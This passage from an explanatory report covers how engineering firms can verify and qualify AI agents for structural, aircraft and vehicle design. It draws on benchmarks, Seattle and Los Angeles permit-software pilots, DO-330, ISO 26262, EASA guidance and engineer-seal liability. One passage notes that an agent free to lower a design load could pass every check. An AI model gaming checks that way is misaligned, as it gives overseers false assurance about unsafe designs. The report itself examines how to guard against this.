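A missed fault usually costs far more than a false alarm. If a reviewer misses two swapped pins, the firm may have to correct the design and order a new batch of boards. Dumont and colleagues estimate that this costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes weeks to months of delay. An engineer can check a false alarm against a datasheet in a few minutes. If a new batch costs $30,000 and a false alarm costs $10 of an engineer's time, one missed fault is as expensive as 3,000 false alarms.

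Thousands of false alarms would still be a problem, because an engineer who has dismissed fifty in a row may then dismiss a real one without reading it.

Software can miss fewer faults if it clears an item only when it has proof. *An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (2026) used this approach to find signals that a product's self-diagnosis does not monitor. A language model extracted pin functions from component specifications, and the system cleared a signal only if it could trace a path through the circuit's list of connections. It never cleared an unmonitored signal by mistake, but it failed to clear 3 percent of the monitored signals on one board and 22 percent on a hard-disk drive, and engineers would have to review those by hand.

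*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) also measured both kinds of error, in automatic checks of factory simulations built by agents. The checks flagged 16 of 30 models with silent errors and 21 of 207 correct models. More than half of the alarms were therefore false, and the checks missed almost half of the faulty models. They could not detect wrong time units, just as GKN's solver could not detect wrong load units.

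A firm can measure how many faults an agent misses and how often it raises false alarms on the firm's own drawings and schematics. The firm could take fifty old designs whose faults were later found and corrected, give the agent the uncorrected versions, and count how many of the faults it reports. Testing the agent on the corrected versions would show how often it reports faults that aren't there. An agent that does reasonably well can review every drawing before an engineer does, since its false alarms take little time to dismiss. But until the firm knows how many faults the agent misses, engineers should not shorten their own review because the agent found nothing.

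## Structural design of buildings

Designing a building's structure involves much the same stages as designing the pump bracket, plus a final one in which a public authority reviews the plans before construction can begin. Agents can do several of these stages well once someone has given them the loads and the frame layout, and researchers have mostly tested them from that point on. The software some cities now use to pre-check permit plans covers very little of the structure.

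### From an empty site to a permit

For a two-storey office building with a steel frame and concrete floors, the structural engineer starts by setting the loads. These include the weight of the building, the people and furniture on each floor, snow, wind and, in some places, earthquakes. Building codes give minimum loads for each type of room, but someone has to find out what each room will be used for.

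The engineer then chooses the structural system, deciding where the columns stand and what stops the frame from swaying, such as diagonal braces or stiff joints. This choice determines the load path, the route each load takes through slabs, beams and columns to the ground.

For the analysis, the engineer builds a simplified model in which lines represent beams and columns, and points called nodes mark where they meet. The model also needs supports, the properties of each steel section and load combinations, such as a full floor load with wind from the left. A solver computes the forces in each member. The engineer uses these forces to size the members and design the bolts and welds that connect them, then checks the result against the building code. Finally, the office draws the plans, an engineer seals them and the permit authority reviews them.

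### A beam that passes every check

One of the floor beams spans 8 m and rests freely on a column at each end. The beams are 4 m apart. The engineer allows 3 kN/m² for the weight of the floor and 2 kN/m² for people and furniture, so each metre of beam carries 5 × 4 = 20 kN. The bending moment is greatest in the middle of the beam:

wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kNm

The section modulus measures how well a cross-section resists bending. For steel that yields at 355 MPa, the beam needs a section modulus of

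160 kNm / 355 MPa ≈ 451 cm³

before safety factors. Limits on sag often require a deeper beam at this span, but software computes the sag from the same 20 kN/m.

If the tenant plans to use the room as an archive, the files raise the imposed load from 2 to 4.5 kN/m². The beam then carries 30 kN/m, the moment is 240 kNm and the required section modulus is about 676 cm³. A beam with only 451 cm³ would reach a calculated stress of 532 MPa, 50 percent above the yield stress. Yet every calculation and code check on the first beam still passes, because they all use 20 kN/m. The error also carries down the load path. The engineer designs the connection at each end for 80 kN, but it has to carry 120 kN.

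Safety factors make the error harder to notice. If the code multiplies loads by 1.5, the engineer designs for 30 kN/m and chooses a beam with a section modulus of 676 cm³. Under the weight of the files, this beam just reaches its yield stress. The floor would probably stay up for years, but it would have no margin left for weak steel, poor workmanship or an even heavier load.

An agent can look up the building code's load for an archive at least as easily as a person can, provided the floor plan labels the room as an archive. If the plan labels it as an office and the tenant mentioned the files only in a meeting, the agent has no record showing that the archive load applies.

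An error in the load path can be more serious than an error in the size of a load. If the architect removes a ground-floor column to widen the entrance, the column above it may then rest on the middle of this beam. A column that carries 100 kN adds a moment of PL/4 = 200 kNm, which more than doubles the original 160 kNm. An agent given the beam as a separate task can't know about the column. People make such mistakes too, as in the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse of 1981, where a changed connection altered the load path.

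### Building the analysis model

Agents that analyse structures leave the calculation to conventional software, as GKN's agent did. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that a language model understood beams qualitatively but was not reliable enough with numbers, so the researchers had it write code for OpenSees, an open-source solver.

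Frames are harder to model than single beams because their members must join correctly. If a beam and a column end at the same point but have separate nodes, they look connected on screen but pass no force to each other. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that errors accumulate as the number of modelling steps grows.

Researchers have reduced these errors by giving each agent a small part of the job. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) used one agent to split a building into floors and others to place the nodes, beams, slabs, columns, supports and loads. Conventional checks looked for duplicate nodes and members with unconnected ends. Further agents turned the result into a script for SAP2000, a commercial analysis program.

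The system modelled ten irregular buildings ten times each. A run counted as correct only if every monitored result was within 1 percent of a model the researchers had built by hand, and 90 percent of the runs met this standard. In the failed runs, agents had given some members the wrong section properties, left out loads or added loads that nobody had specified. A missing load triggers no error message, but an engineer can quickly check for one by comparing the total force at the supports with the total load they expect the building to carry. This check would reveal a floor with no load, but not the error in the archive's load, because the engineer's total would include the same 2 kN/m².

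Geng and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the whole script in one go, and neither produced a correct structural model. This is weak evidence of how a current agent would perform, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini lacked the SAP2000 command templates that the multi-agent system had. Many of their failures were easy to notice, since SAP2000 could import only 4 percent of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47 percent of Gemini's.

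In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 150 tasks, a third of which started from drawings. They compared each structural model with a reference, including its geometry, supports, section properties, loads and load combinations. On 50 well-specified text tasks, they tested nine AI models with general instructions, and again with specialised instructions and checks for each type of structure. The table compares the results with those of Geng and colleagues and of *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by the same group.

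| Test | What the agents received | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in three analysis programs | Text | 593 of 600 |
| Irregular 3D buildings (Geng and colleagues) | Text | 90% |
| Various structures, general instructions (Qin and colleagues) | Text | 22.0% |
| The same structures, specialised instructions (Qin and colleagues) | Text | 82.9% |
| Various structures (Qin and colleagues) | Images or CAD drawings | 53.2% |

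With general instructions, 856 of 1,350 runs produced an analysis that the solver could execute, but only 337 produced a model that matched the reference. At least 61 percent of the executable analyses therefore used a model that differed from the reference. With specialised instructions, that minimum fell to 9 percent. Some of the differing models may have been valid, since engineers can simplify the same frame in different ways and Qin and colleagues accepted only one. Even so, a successful solver run is poor evidence that the model is right.

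The drawing results matter because architects normally supply drawings rather than written descriptions of every node. The agents recognised the type of structure in 80 percent of the applicable runs but built a matching model in only 54 percent.

Qin and colleagues also gave the agents requests with missing, conflicting or unrealistic information. The agents asked for clarification in 96 percent of the cases that called for it. An agent would therefore probably notice a missing floor load, but it has much less reason to question a load of 20 kN/m, which is ordinary for an office beam.

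### Sizing members and checking them

Once the structural model is right, software can test each choice of steel section in seconds. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these fast checks to let agents correct their own designs. The agents propose a design, a solver analyses it, and conventional software compares the results with design-code limits on stress, sag and the slenderness of members. If a beam exceeds the sag limit by 21 percent, the language model receives that figure and an instruction to use a deeper section or stronger material. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

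Without the loop, 25 of 44 test designs complied, and none of the trusses or multi-storey frames did. The result was the same whether one agent had all the tools or five agents divided the work. With the loop, 98.6 percent of runs ended in a compliant design, and the designs used about 6 percent less material on average. Switching language models made no detectable difference in a small test, which suggests that the solver and the code checker produced most of the improvement.

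About six of the 440 runs failed, all of them on frames. The loop can resize a column but can't move it, so it could not repair a frame with a poor layout. In these cases the system reported that the design did not comply and left the decision to the engineer.

The 98.6 percent figure covers only the limits the researchers programmed. Their structures were simplified two-dimensional frames, trusses and beams, and the system did not design bolts or welds. Connections need their own tests, since a frame can fail at a joint even if all its members comply.

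The loop would also have sized the archive's beam for the wrong load. When it refines a design that already complies, its rules require the language model to leave the span and load unchanged. This is sensible, because an agent that could lower the load could easily pass every check, but it means someone else has to get the load right.

Sizing and checking members is easier to delegate than deciding the loads and the load path, because the solver shows within seconds that a beam is too small but gives no warning that a load is wrong. Luo and colleagues' system shows the user the dimensions, supports and loads and waits for confirmation before it starts the analysis. This is a good point for human approval, provided the engineer compares the loads with what the client has said about the building. The agent can then try any number of steel sections without further approval.

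### Reading the building code

Programmers had already turned the building code's limits into software, so Luo and colleagues' agents did not have to interpret the code. The system also retrieves clauses from two Chinese standards so that engineers can trace violations to them. When the researchers removed this feature, the compliance rate in their test stayed at 100 percent.

Agents are less reliable when they have to interpret a clause. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 language models on the Hong Kong fire safety code. Commercial models answered about 80 to 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, human experts rated the answers only about 50 to 70 percent accurate, and most had major problems. The lower range is a better guide to performance in practice, because engineers rarely have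 a set of possible answers to choose from.

Letting the models reason for longer did not significantly improve their accuracy. The automatic scores the researchers tried did not correlate with accuracy, so a firm can't yet rely on such scores to grade an agent's advice on building codes. The test covered fire safety, and results for structural codes may differ.

An engineer can reduce the risk by asking the agent for the exact clause and reading it in the code. This catches an invented or misquoted rule but may miss an exception in another chapter, so the engineer still has to know roughly how the chapters relate to each other.

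### What permit software decides in Los Angeles and Seattle

After the fires of January 2025, LA County (2025) began offering owners of damaged single-family homes eCheck, a tool made by the company Archistar. The owner uploads the plans and receives a report listing which rules they pass or fail. The City of Los Angeles also offers a version, and the Mayor's Office made participation in its beta test optional.

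Seattle tested a similar tool, CivCheck, on applications for small residential buildings. The tool uses AI to read the plans and turn them into structured data, then runs conventional checks on it. LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) and the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describe what each tool covers.

| | Los Angeles County | Seattle |
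|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | Distances to the boundary, building height, room sizes, alarms, windows, stairs | Whether documents are complete, plus 67 zoning and building rules |
| Structural checks | None: structural plans and calculations are outside its scope | Two of the 67: design criteria and foundation drainage |
| What people still decide | Staff review the plans and the report | Staff carry out the normal review in full |
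| Measured result | No accuracy figure in the county's presentation | 48 of 55 faults caught at intake; agreement with reviewers on 91.7% of plan checks |

Both tools cover rules that a person can check by measuring or counting on a drawing, so neither would cover the size of the archive's beam. In Seattle, structural reviewers were more sceptical than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering.

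Reviewers had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting 29 applications at intake, where staff check whether an application is complete. CivCheck had checks for only 55 of these reasons and caught 48, which is 87 percent of those it checked for but 53 percent of the total. The missed reasons matter because each review cycle takes about a month, and applicants avoid another cycle only if they fix every problem beforehand. City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) concludes that coverage matters as much as accuracy.

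Seattle estimated that the tool's existing checks would cut the median time at intake from 54.5 days to 29 if applicants fixed every fault the tool found. The city recommended a live trial for completeness checks only.

For the plan review, the software made 1,262 checks on 57 applications. In 6.4 percent of the checks, it wrongly passed an item that reviewers wanted corrected. That is about 81 items, or more than one per application. The agreement rate of 91.7 percent may overstate how well the software finds faults, because it includes all the requirements that applicants had met. The city's report doesn't give the total number of corrections that reviewers asked for, so the share of faults that the software missed is unknown. If the total were 200, for example, the software would have missed about two in five.

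### Do agents apply codes more consistently than people?

Supporters of automated checking argue that it is more consistent than human review. Seattle's building codes contain thousands of requirements, and a tired reviewer may forget one or interpret it differently from a colleague, while software can apply each rule to every plan. The city expects its tool to make reviews more consistent and reduce the potential for bias.

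The argument is strong for the deterministic checks in these systems but weaker for the language models that supply the data. Qin and colleagues ran each task three times with every AI model, at the setting meant to minimise random variation. Even with specialised instructions, 27 percent of task-model combinations succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

In Seattle's intake test of 29 applications, the CivCheck software found no faults that staff had overlooked. It flagged four missing land surveys that staff had not asked for, but staff had waived all four on purpose. One project was on a steep site, where the rules normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. After consulting the city's geotechnical team, staff decided that the slope didn't matter. The software applied the rule consistently, but requiring the surveys would have cost these applicants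 time and money.

Seattle's plan review test can't show whether CivCheck is more accurate than human reviewers, because the city treated its reviewers' decisions as correct. CivCheck flagged about 24 items, or 1.9 percent of those it checked, as failing when reviewers approved the design. Seattle counted these as unnecessary flags, though a few may have been real faults that the reviewers missed. A fairer test would give the same plans to several reviewers and to the software, and have independent experts resolve the disagreements.

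Software is most likely to do better than people on simple rules that apply to almost every building. In Seattle's sample, missing or misplaced smoke and carbon monoxide alarms were the most common faults among the building-code checks, each with an error rate of 44 percent. One reviewer in the trial said the tool left more time for complicated code issues by catching common minor corrections.

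## Aircraft and car rules for trusting a design tool

In Seattle's trial, staff still reviewed every plan in full after the software had checked it. The software can save reviewers time only if the city lets some of the software's checks replace theirs. Aircraft and car makers have long faced the same decision with conventional tools, such as code generators and test programs, and they have standards for making it. Under these standards, a firm that checks less of a tool's output needs more evidence that the tool works.

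### Aviation's rule for unchecked output

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that lists objectives for each stage of development and the evidence that shows a team has met them. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the software tools the team uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the two as one way to comply with its regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

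Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification means assembling formal evidence that the team can trust the tool for that use. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's aim, which is that a team should be able to trust the tool no less than the process it replaces. An agent that reviews code would therefore have to be as dependable as the human review it replaces, but not perfect. A team doesn't need to qualify an agent that writes flight code if the team reviews and tests that code as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for code written by a programmer.

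The amount of evidence needed to trust a tool depends on how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C grades software by the possible effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Three criteria describe what an error in the tool could do to that software. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, the software level and the criterion together determine the tool's qualification level, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

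| Criterion | What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error, because the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss an error, when the team also uses the tool's result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

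A tool that writes code can put a fault directly into the aircraft, while a checking tool can only miss a fault that came from elsewhere, which another check may still catch. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) describes these overlapping checks as filters. For the most critical software, criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 because under criterion 2 the team relies on the tool to justify removing one of the filters.

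If nobody verifies its output, an agent working on level A flight-control code needs TQL-1 to write the code but only TQL-5 to check it against the company's coding standard. The requirement rises to TQL-4 if the team also skips some of its tests because the agent found nothing wrong. The levels differ because an error has different consequences in each case, even if the agent and its error rate are the same.

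At TQL-5, the team has to define what it needs from the tool and show that the tool meets those needs in the setting where the team will use it. TQL-4 also requires a description of every function in the tool, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches its description.

DO-178C applies only to airborne software, so it doesn't govern load calculations like GKN's. Pothon notes that other industries can use DO-330 if they define their own criteria. If those criteria were similar to the airborne ones, GKN's agent would count as a tool that can insert an error. An engineer read the agent's script and inspected the solver files, and such verification can make qualification unnecessary.

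### How car makers rate their tools

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, reaches a similar result by rating each tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI1 if the firm can argue that a malfunction could not introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection depends on how confident the firm is that something in its process would prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* defines TD1 as high confidence, TD2 as medium confidence and TD3 as all other cases. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

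| | TD1: high confidence of detection | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: the tool cannot affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: the tool may affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the firm needs stronger grounds for trusting the tool, not that the tool is more trustworthy. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3 tools, itemis' *Tool Qualification* explains that the standard offers four methods, and how strongly it recommends each one depends on how dangerous a failure of the car's function would be. The firm can cite documented earlier use of the tool, assess how the supplier developed it, validate it with tests, or use a tool developed to a safety standard.

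TD3, often described as "low" confidence, covers everything for which a firm hasn't established high or medium confidence, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. TD1 needs strong arguments and evidence. A firm that has never measured how well its reviewers catch an agent's errors should therefore start at TD3, even if the reviewers seem careful.

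A TCL applies to a tool as used in a particular process. NXP, a chip maker, rated one of its configuration tools TCL1 although errors in the tool could affect safety. One possible fault was a wrong configuration schema, and NXP's assessment lists three checks that would catch it: other software would identify the fault when loading the file, people would review the results before production use, and comparing configurations generated from two file formats would reveal differences. Another firm using the same tool without these checks could not claim the same rating.

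Not every tool has to reach TCL1. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* explains that the goal is high confidence in the whole development flow, and that firms may use TCL2 and TCL3 tools once they have qualified them.

### A brake controller with and without an independent test

An anti-lock brake controller releases pressure when a wheel slips too much. If a car travels at 20 metres per second while the rim of its tyre turns at 17, the slip is

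(20 − 17) / 20 = 15 percent

Tyres on a paved road grip best at roughly 15 percent slip. Suppose an agent tuning the brake controller proposes the slip at which the controller should release the brake, along with a dozen other parameters. If the agent proposes 50 percent instead of 15, the wheels come much closer to locking and the driver may lose the ability to steer, so the agent's impact is clearly TI2.

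In one version of the process, software tests every proposed set of parameters in hundreds of simulated stops on dry, wet and icy roads, then in stops on a test rig with real brake hardware. The software blocks any set that exceeds the limits for stopping distance and steering, which a separate team wrote before the agent started and which the agent can't change. If the firm can show that these tests catch wrong parameters with high confidence, detection is rated TD1 and the agent TCL1, so the agent needs no qualification, whichever language model it uses.

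In the other version, the agent writes its parameters directly into the production file, so error detection is rated TD3 and the agent TCL3. Because brake failures are among the most dangerous, the firm would have to meet the strictest recommendations for qualifying the agent. Having an engineer glance at the numbers would help only a little, because the engineer would probably notice a threshold of 50 percent but might accept 22 percent. The firm could then claim TD2 at best.

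ISO 26262 attaches no probabilities to these ratings, but a simple calculation shows how checking replaces trust. Suppose the firm accepts that at most one proposal in 10,000 leads to a wrong set of parameters in production. If the agent's error rate is p and the tests catch a share d of the errors, then

p × (1 − d) ≤ 0.0001

The last column of the table gives the number of runs, all correct, that would support the permitted error rate at 95 percent confidence. It uses the same formula as the pass^k figures for GKN's agent.

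| Share of errors the tests catch | Highest permitted error rate for the agent | Correct runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

With the best tests, the firm can use an agent that is wrong one time in ten, but it then has to prove that the tests are that good. To show that they catch 99.9 percent of errors, the firm would have to plant about 3,000 errors and catch them all. This is still much easier than proving the agent's reliability, because software can plant errors in a simulation overnight. The result also remains useful after the firm changes the agent's model, as long as the planted errors resemble the new model's errors.

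The simulator is also a tool that could miss an error, so the firm has to rate it too. The rig with real hardware can expose a mistake in the simulated brakes. A second language model would be a weaker check. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different providers.

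### Why an agent is hard to qualify

Aviation's process makes it difficult to qualify an agent once and then stop checking its output, partly because under DO-330 a qualified tool should be deterministic, and an agent's output varies.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional program for proving properties of software, warns that each release that changes the program's capabilities may require a new qualification under DO-330. The documents for qualification would include the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a verification plan and a process for handling anomalies. Developers would also need controls to ensure that they used only the qualified version.

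The FAA's circular calls for an impact analysis when a previously qualified tool or its operating environment changes. Developers of conventional software can usually say which functions they changed, so they can limit the new tests. A customer of an AI company may know only that the model has a new version number, and in that case has to repeat all the tests. A firm can avoid surprise updates by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it has to give up improvements or qualify each new model it adopts.

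The hardest requirement to meet may be describing the tool. From TQL-4 upwards, the description has to cover all the tool's functions and features. Nobody can write such a description for an agent that can run any command and write new programs. TQL-5 is more realistic because the team has to describe only the functions it needs. A team might define a narrow job, such as finding variables without a stated unit, and test the agent on that. Pothon notes that a team lacking the data for TQL-4 may qualify a tool at TQL-5 instead, if it claims credit only for what the tool checks directly. An agent would then be an additional check, and the team could not use it to justify dropping any other check.

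The car standard's method of relying on a tool's earlier use doesn't suit agents much better. A year of successful brake tuning is relevant evidence only if the model, instructions and task stay largely the same. ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety, may give firms a more suitable procedure. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from ELISA (2026), an open-source project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

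### Verifying every output instead

A firm can avoid most of these problems by leaving the agent unqualified and verifying everything it produces. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) supports this approach for AI tools that aviation companies use. EASA says that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If a company relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

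A second, conventional tool can do part of the verification. A program that checks level A code against a coding standard needs to be qualified only to TQL-5, which is far easier than qualifying an agent that writes the code. But code that follows the standard may still move the rudder the wrong way, so the team also needs tests based on what the aircraft should do.

Tan tried a similar arrangement on the structural analysis of a section of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. Tan divided the work into 17 units and decided in advance whether AI would take part in each, how its output would be accepted, and what would happen if the evidence fell short. The AI wrote a program that generated the CAD model. It passed all 23 deterministic checks on its first attempt, and conventional tools then calculated the stresses.

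The computed stresses looked favourable, but the analysis didn't pass the stress criteria because it lacked sufficient evidence of mesh convergence, which Tan had required. Mesh convergence means that the stresses no longer change much as the elements become smaller. The workflow therefore referred the question for engineering judgement. Without a rule fixed beforehand, an engineer with a deadline could easily have accepted the low stresses. Tan, who developed the method, ran the demonstration only once, so it shows that the rules can be applied but not how many faults the checks would miss.

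Tan also warns that neither a passed check nor human acceptance proves that an output meets the engineers' real needs. So "fully and independently verified" is a demanding condition, which an engineer does not meet by skimming a stress report. The approach is most useful where complete checks take little effort, as with the format and units of a load file.

### Whom EASA's AI levels cover

EASA has also developed rules specifically for AI. Its March 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) has three main levels, each with two sublevels. These describe how an AI system and its end user divide decisions and actions, whereas the chip software vendors' levels mostly describe how much of the work their agents can do.

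| Level | What the AI system does | Role of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments human abilities, for example by gathering information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Performs predefined tasks that serve the user's goal | Oversees the system and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the user on a shared goal, with tasks moving between them in real time | Oversees the system and can override it |
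| 3A | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitors remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts on them without supervision | None |

At levels 1 and 2, the end user remains accountable for the operation. EASA says that accountability at level 3 will need to be considered separately, because people hand full authority to the system. In Issue 02, EASA is also cautious about critical functions. For systems trained on labelled data, it would initially accept no AI components at its two highest software and hardware assurance levels.

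Issue 02 does not assign a level to an agent that does design work, such as sizing a bracket, although an engineer supervising one might seem to fit level 2A. EASA wrote the levels for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Issue 02 applies to systems on board aircraft and to AI that supports air operations, air traffic control, maintenance, training, aerodromes and environmental protection. Design companies that introduce AI into these areas, for example by developing a cockpit system, would have to consider the effect on their own processes, including their design methods.

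EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, published in November 2025, has the same operational focus. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's plan for the work lists holders of design approvals among the affected parties, so the second proposal could still matter to design offices.

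In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds level 3 systems and further AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA's announcement does not mention design tools. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows AI-based tools as separate work from both the rulemaking and Issue 03. For now, a company that uses an agent in design has EASA's general principle about verified outputs and, for airborne software, DO-330, but it has no AI level to apply.

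### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a broader rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. How much oversight is needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

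Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, law enforcement and the operation of critical infrastructure. A design agent usually meets neither condition. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift that uses AI to detect a collision and apply its emergency brake. That AI is a safety component of the forklift. An agent that calculated the thickness of the brake disc is used only during design, and the disc has to meet the rules for machinery regardless of who designed it.

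The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment that postponed them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani, who write from a trade-union perspective, object that workers will have to wait for the European Commission to transfer the safeguards into machinery law, which it has until August 2028 to do. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

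The Act also applies to aircraft and cars indirectly, leaving most of their requirements to sector law. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The article will therefore take effect in aviation mainly through EASA's own rules, with the same focus on systems in operation.

A design firm could still adopt Article 14 voluntarily, but it would not have to approve each step an agent takes. The article generally allows human-on-the-loop oversight, so an agent could tune brake parameters overnight if a competent person could stop it and reject the result. The article sets no minimum share of errors that this person must catch, and the firm would need to know what share they catch before claiming TD1 or TD2 for human review.

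## Sealed plans and the engineer who answers for them

Some plans need an engineer's seal, a stamp with the name and licence number of a professional engineer (PE). US licensing law has no equivalent of tool qualification for these plans. The engineer who seals them answers for them, no matter who or what prepared them. States exempt some industrial work from these rules, so the pump bracket may never need a seal, but plans for most large buildings and public works do. Courts and licensing boards settled much of what a seal means decades before AI agents existed, in cases where engineers had delegated work to other people.

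### One rod or two at the Hyatt Regency

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The fourth-floor walkway hung from the ceiling on steel rods, with the second-floor walkway hanging directly below it. Each walkway rested on steel cross beams. The rods passed through holes in the beams, and a nut under each beam held it up.

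In the structural engineers' original drawing, one continuous rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. The steel fabricator proposed two shorter rods. The upper one would end just below the fourth-floor beam, and the lower one would hang from that beam and hold up the second floor. The shorter rods were easier to produce because they didn't need a long screw thread for a nut to reach the fourth floor.

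If each walkway puts a load P on one hanger, the forces are as follows.

| Part | One continuous rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod above the fourth-floor beam | 2P | 2P |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | P | 2P |
| Rod between the two floors | P | P |
| Nut under the second-floor beam | P | P |

The original arrangement resembles two people holding the same rope, one above the other. In the new one, the lower person holds the upper person's ankles, so the upper person's grip has to bear both weights. The rods carry the same forces either way, so an engineer who checked only the rods would have found nothing wrong with the change.

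The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the collapse and found that even the original connection would have had only about 60 percent of the strength that the city's building code required. Doubling the load cut this to about 30 percent. The load on the evening of the collapse was 31 percent of what a connection that met the code should have withstood, so the continuous rods would probably have held.

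Nobody had calculated the strength of the connection. The engineers said that fabricators customarily design such connections, while the fabricator took the engineers' drawing to show a finished design. The engineering firm reviewed the fabricator's detailed drawings, which showed two rods, and approved them. When the architects asked about the change, the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, assured them it was sound. After part of the lobby roof fell during construction in 1979, the firm committed to checking the steel connections there but still did not calculate the strength of this one.

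Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board* (1988), the state's Court of Appeals upheld the revocations. The court accepted that an engineer may have a fabricator design a connection. But it held that the engineer who seals the plans remains responsible for the design's safety, and that an industry custom can't transfer this duty.

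A firm that uses agents can easily create the same gap. Luo and colleagues' agents, for example, size beams and columns but don't design the bolts or welds that connect them. If the engineer assumes that the agent's code check covered the connections, and the fabricator assumes that the engineer did, nobody calculates them.

### Case 24-2: a report and a set of plans

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on cases involving unnamed engineers. In Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a client asked "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. The report was to include an analysis of monitoring data from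 the site.

Engineer A's mentor, who used to review the drafts, had recently retired. Engineer A entered the client's information into AI software and had it draft the report and the plans. The software was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it.

Engineer A then checked the key facts in the report against journal articles, searched for copied phrases and reworded some passages. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for site conditions. The client was satisfied with the report, although it read as if two people had written it. But the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required, so the client sent them back for revision.

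One of the board's three rulings was that Engineer A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had verified the text thoroughly, which kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control. However, Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources.

The board ruled that using an AI drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without keeping "responsible charge" over the tool and its output. It also ruled that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although it recommended considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

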